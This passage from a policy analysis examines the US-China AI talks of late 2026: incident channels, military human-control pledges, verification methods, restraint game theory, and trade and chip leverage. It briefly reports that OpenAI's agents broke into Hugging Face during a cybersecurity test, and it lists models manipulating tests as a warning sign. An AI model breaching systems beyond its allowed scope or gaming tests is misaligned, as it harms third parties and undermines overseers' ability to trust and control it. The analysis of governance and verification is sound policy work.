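The two items that are easiest to check reveal almost nothing about AI. The governments promised to set up a channel, but neither text requires them to use it, so a government could keep its promise without reporting any incidents. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

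If both governments promised to report serious incidents, either would break that promise by keeping quiet about one it knew of. The other could discover the breach only by learning of the incident in some other way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the episode as a reason for the two countries to keep talking. This incident would have been fairly easy to check because the victim was another company. If the agents had tampered only with OpenAI's own computers, the Chinese government would have needed a leak, a spy or the company's own account to find out.

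A government could estimate how honestly the other side reports incidents by comparing its reports with the incidents the government had discovered itself. If American agencies knew of ten Chinese incidents and China had reported all ten, this would be encouraging but weak evidence of honesty. A country that reported only 74% of its incidents would still have reported all ten about one time in twenty, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. The real share could be even lower, because a government has the most reason to report incidents that others are likely to discover anyway.

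The two governments would also need to agree on what to report. An American list of serious incidents might include cyberattacks by AI agents, and a Chinese one might include AI-generated material that threatens the Communist Party. Lonergan notes that China worries that AI could endanger the regime as well as international security. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with technical officials and industry representatives, and a joint review after each incident. The proposed format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. A joint review would let each side question the other's explanation, but it would cover only incidents that both sides knew about.

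The military understanding is harder to check, partly because Bessent described it in several ways in one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during an operation a general has approved would satisfy the last version but violate the first.

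Even with agreed wording, a missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. The evidence would be in command records, software and training manuals, which armed forces guard closely. Even those records could show human involvement when an officer had approved every recommendation within two seconds. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The two countries' 2024 statement on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is much narrower, but outsiders cannot verify compliance with it either.

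Assessing models before deployment is only a topic on Bessent's agenda, but it could become a more useful promise if each government committed its companies to run agreed tests before releasing a model. American inspectors could then download the models whose weights Chinese companies publish and repeat the tests. Chinese inspectors would find it harder to repeat them on American models available only through a company's website, because the company's safeguards would hide some of what the models can do.

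### The joint paper of November 24

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, 12 researchers from China, the United States and Europe published a paper on how such promises could be checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims. For example, the goal "AI must stay under human control" could become the claim "No model may start a training run without a named person's approval", which an inspector could check by looking for runs that have no approval.

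Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Examples from other work show how each could apply to a particular claim.

**Oversight.** If a company claims that it tests every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, an outside evaluator could read the test records, interview the staff and repeat some of the tests. METR already has this kind of access at Anthropic. The evaluator can also notice problems that the rules did not anticipate, but needs access to a lot of information, most of which a company would not want a rival government to learn. A United Nations brief warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside checks.

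**Proof.** Engineers at Amodo, which builds verification hardware, suggest in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that inspectors might want to confirm that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests. The owner could run a program, approved by both governments, that compares the running model with a fingerprint of the tested one. Lawfare explains that privacy-preserving methods can let the other side confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. One such method is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya treats it as a backup in case the technique matures, and would rather rerun the work on isolated computers for now.

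A government might claim that a data centre runs finished models but trains no new ones. Inspectors could test this claim with the network taps and random checks in Cankaya's design, without the owner having to explain what any customer was doing.

The approaches can partly make up for one another's gaps. A valid proof that a company is running an approved model does not rule out its having another model in a different building. An employee could tell inspectors about that building, and network devices could then show that unapproved work was happening there.

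Shih and colleagues present all this as material for dialogue, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop verification technology in ways that both can trust. A government would have little reason to connect its most valuable computers to a device that its rival had designed alone. The paper binds neither government, but having researchers from both countries agree on a way to sort the options would save negotiators some time.

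### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan thinks the September results should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they restrain neither side's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War. By this standard, an incident channel can be worthwhile even if nobody can prove that a government always uses it, because one timely warning might prevent a mistaken retaliation.

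*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related argument for regular contact. Some arrangements for this already exist. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

This seems the right way to judge the talks so far. But it also means their success would be poor evidence that a limit on AI could work. A government usually benefits from sharing a warning, whereas it gives something up when it stops a valuable training run.

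### Whether restraint is rational

An interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. This is the main doubt about a limit, and AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls it the assurance dilemma.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how much a country would gain by racing while the other held back. The table shows invented payoffs for one country, and higher numbers are better.

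| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other country shows restraint, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is above 50%, so verification could make a deal possible just by giving each side enough confidence in the other. But if a government valued winning the race alone at 4, racing would be worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*. It would then cheat even if it were certain that the other side was complying, unless it expected a penalty.

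The two governments' beliefs about advanced AI matter as much as the quality of the inspections. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence would see little value in building it first. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, suggests that he puts a high value on winning. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

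### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries could make a deal without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants them to set aside disputes over censorship, surveillance and military use, and agree only on avoiding catastrophes that neither wants. They would choose warning signs in advance. If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

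Her possible warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Of these, the growth in computing power is probably the only one a rival could observe from outside, and it is becoming a weaker sign as algorithms improve. The rest depend on company records or tests, and a Chinese inspector would surely see less of Anthropic's records and tests than METR did.

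Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and carry a large enough penalty to make compliance worthwhile. If a cheater keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. That means more than 1.25 times the gain if the chance is 80%, and more than five times if it is 20%. This rule is sensible for most agreements, but less reassuring if the gain is a lasting lead in the technology that determines who can impose penalties.

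### Trade pressure and chips

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, focus more on getting China to agree to a deal. They argue that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Trade pressure is also useful as a penalty because a government can increase it in steps and remove it again. But it cannot replace inspections, since the government applying it still has to know whether the other side cheated.

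It could also provoke retaliation. After Shenzhen, the two countries still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce, which they may do when Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could strain relations.

In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests instead that Washington consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo warns that technical safety talks will become harder if Washington publicly attributes China's AI progress to loopholes and illicit methods.

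Such an exchange might help with verification, because the United States could sell chips on condition that inspectors may visit them. It would be hard to set that condition on smuggled chips. But more chips in China would make a failed agreement more damaging. The offer may also be losing value. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own. China might still want more advanced chips.

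### Chinese objections and American doubts

A Chinese government spokesperson said on September 29 that China was willing to maintain exchanges through the new intergovernmental channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Tsinghua CISS complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape most of the discussion.

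Chinese experts object to checks that America designs alone. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that US institutions write most of the standards for judging whether US companies' models are safe, and that outsiders can learn little about who assessed them. An expert quoted by AI Safety in China wants reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not join compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She would also limit talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. These objections concern who writes the rules, so they leave room for verification that both countries design.

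Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing another reason for caution, because Chinese security officials can see what they could lose by being open.

The scope of the dialogue could also become a problem. Wang's statement covers safety, prosperity and global rules, while Bessent wants to discuss incidents and model testing. The biological weapons talks suffered from a mandate that combined compliance measures with promises on trade, and any participant could block the result. Two governments may find it easier to agree than 55 did, but they still have to decide whether a deal would include access to technology.

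Supporters of a deal have better answers on how to check a data centre than on how two governments would check each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules for developing advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, says it does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

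Even American companies, which share a government and a legal system, find mutual checks difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models, which were already on sale to the public.
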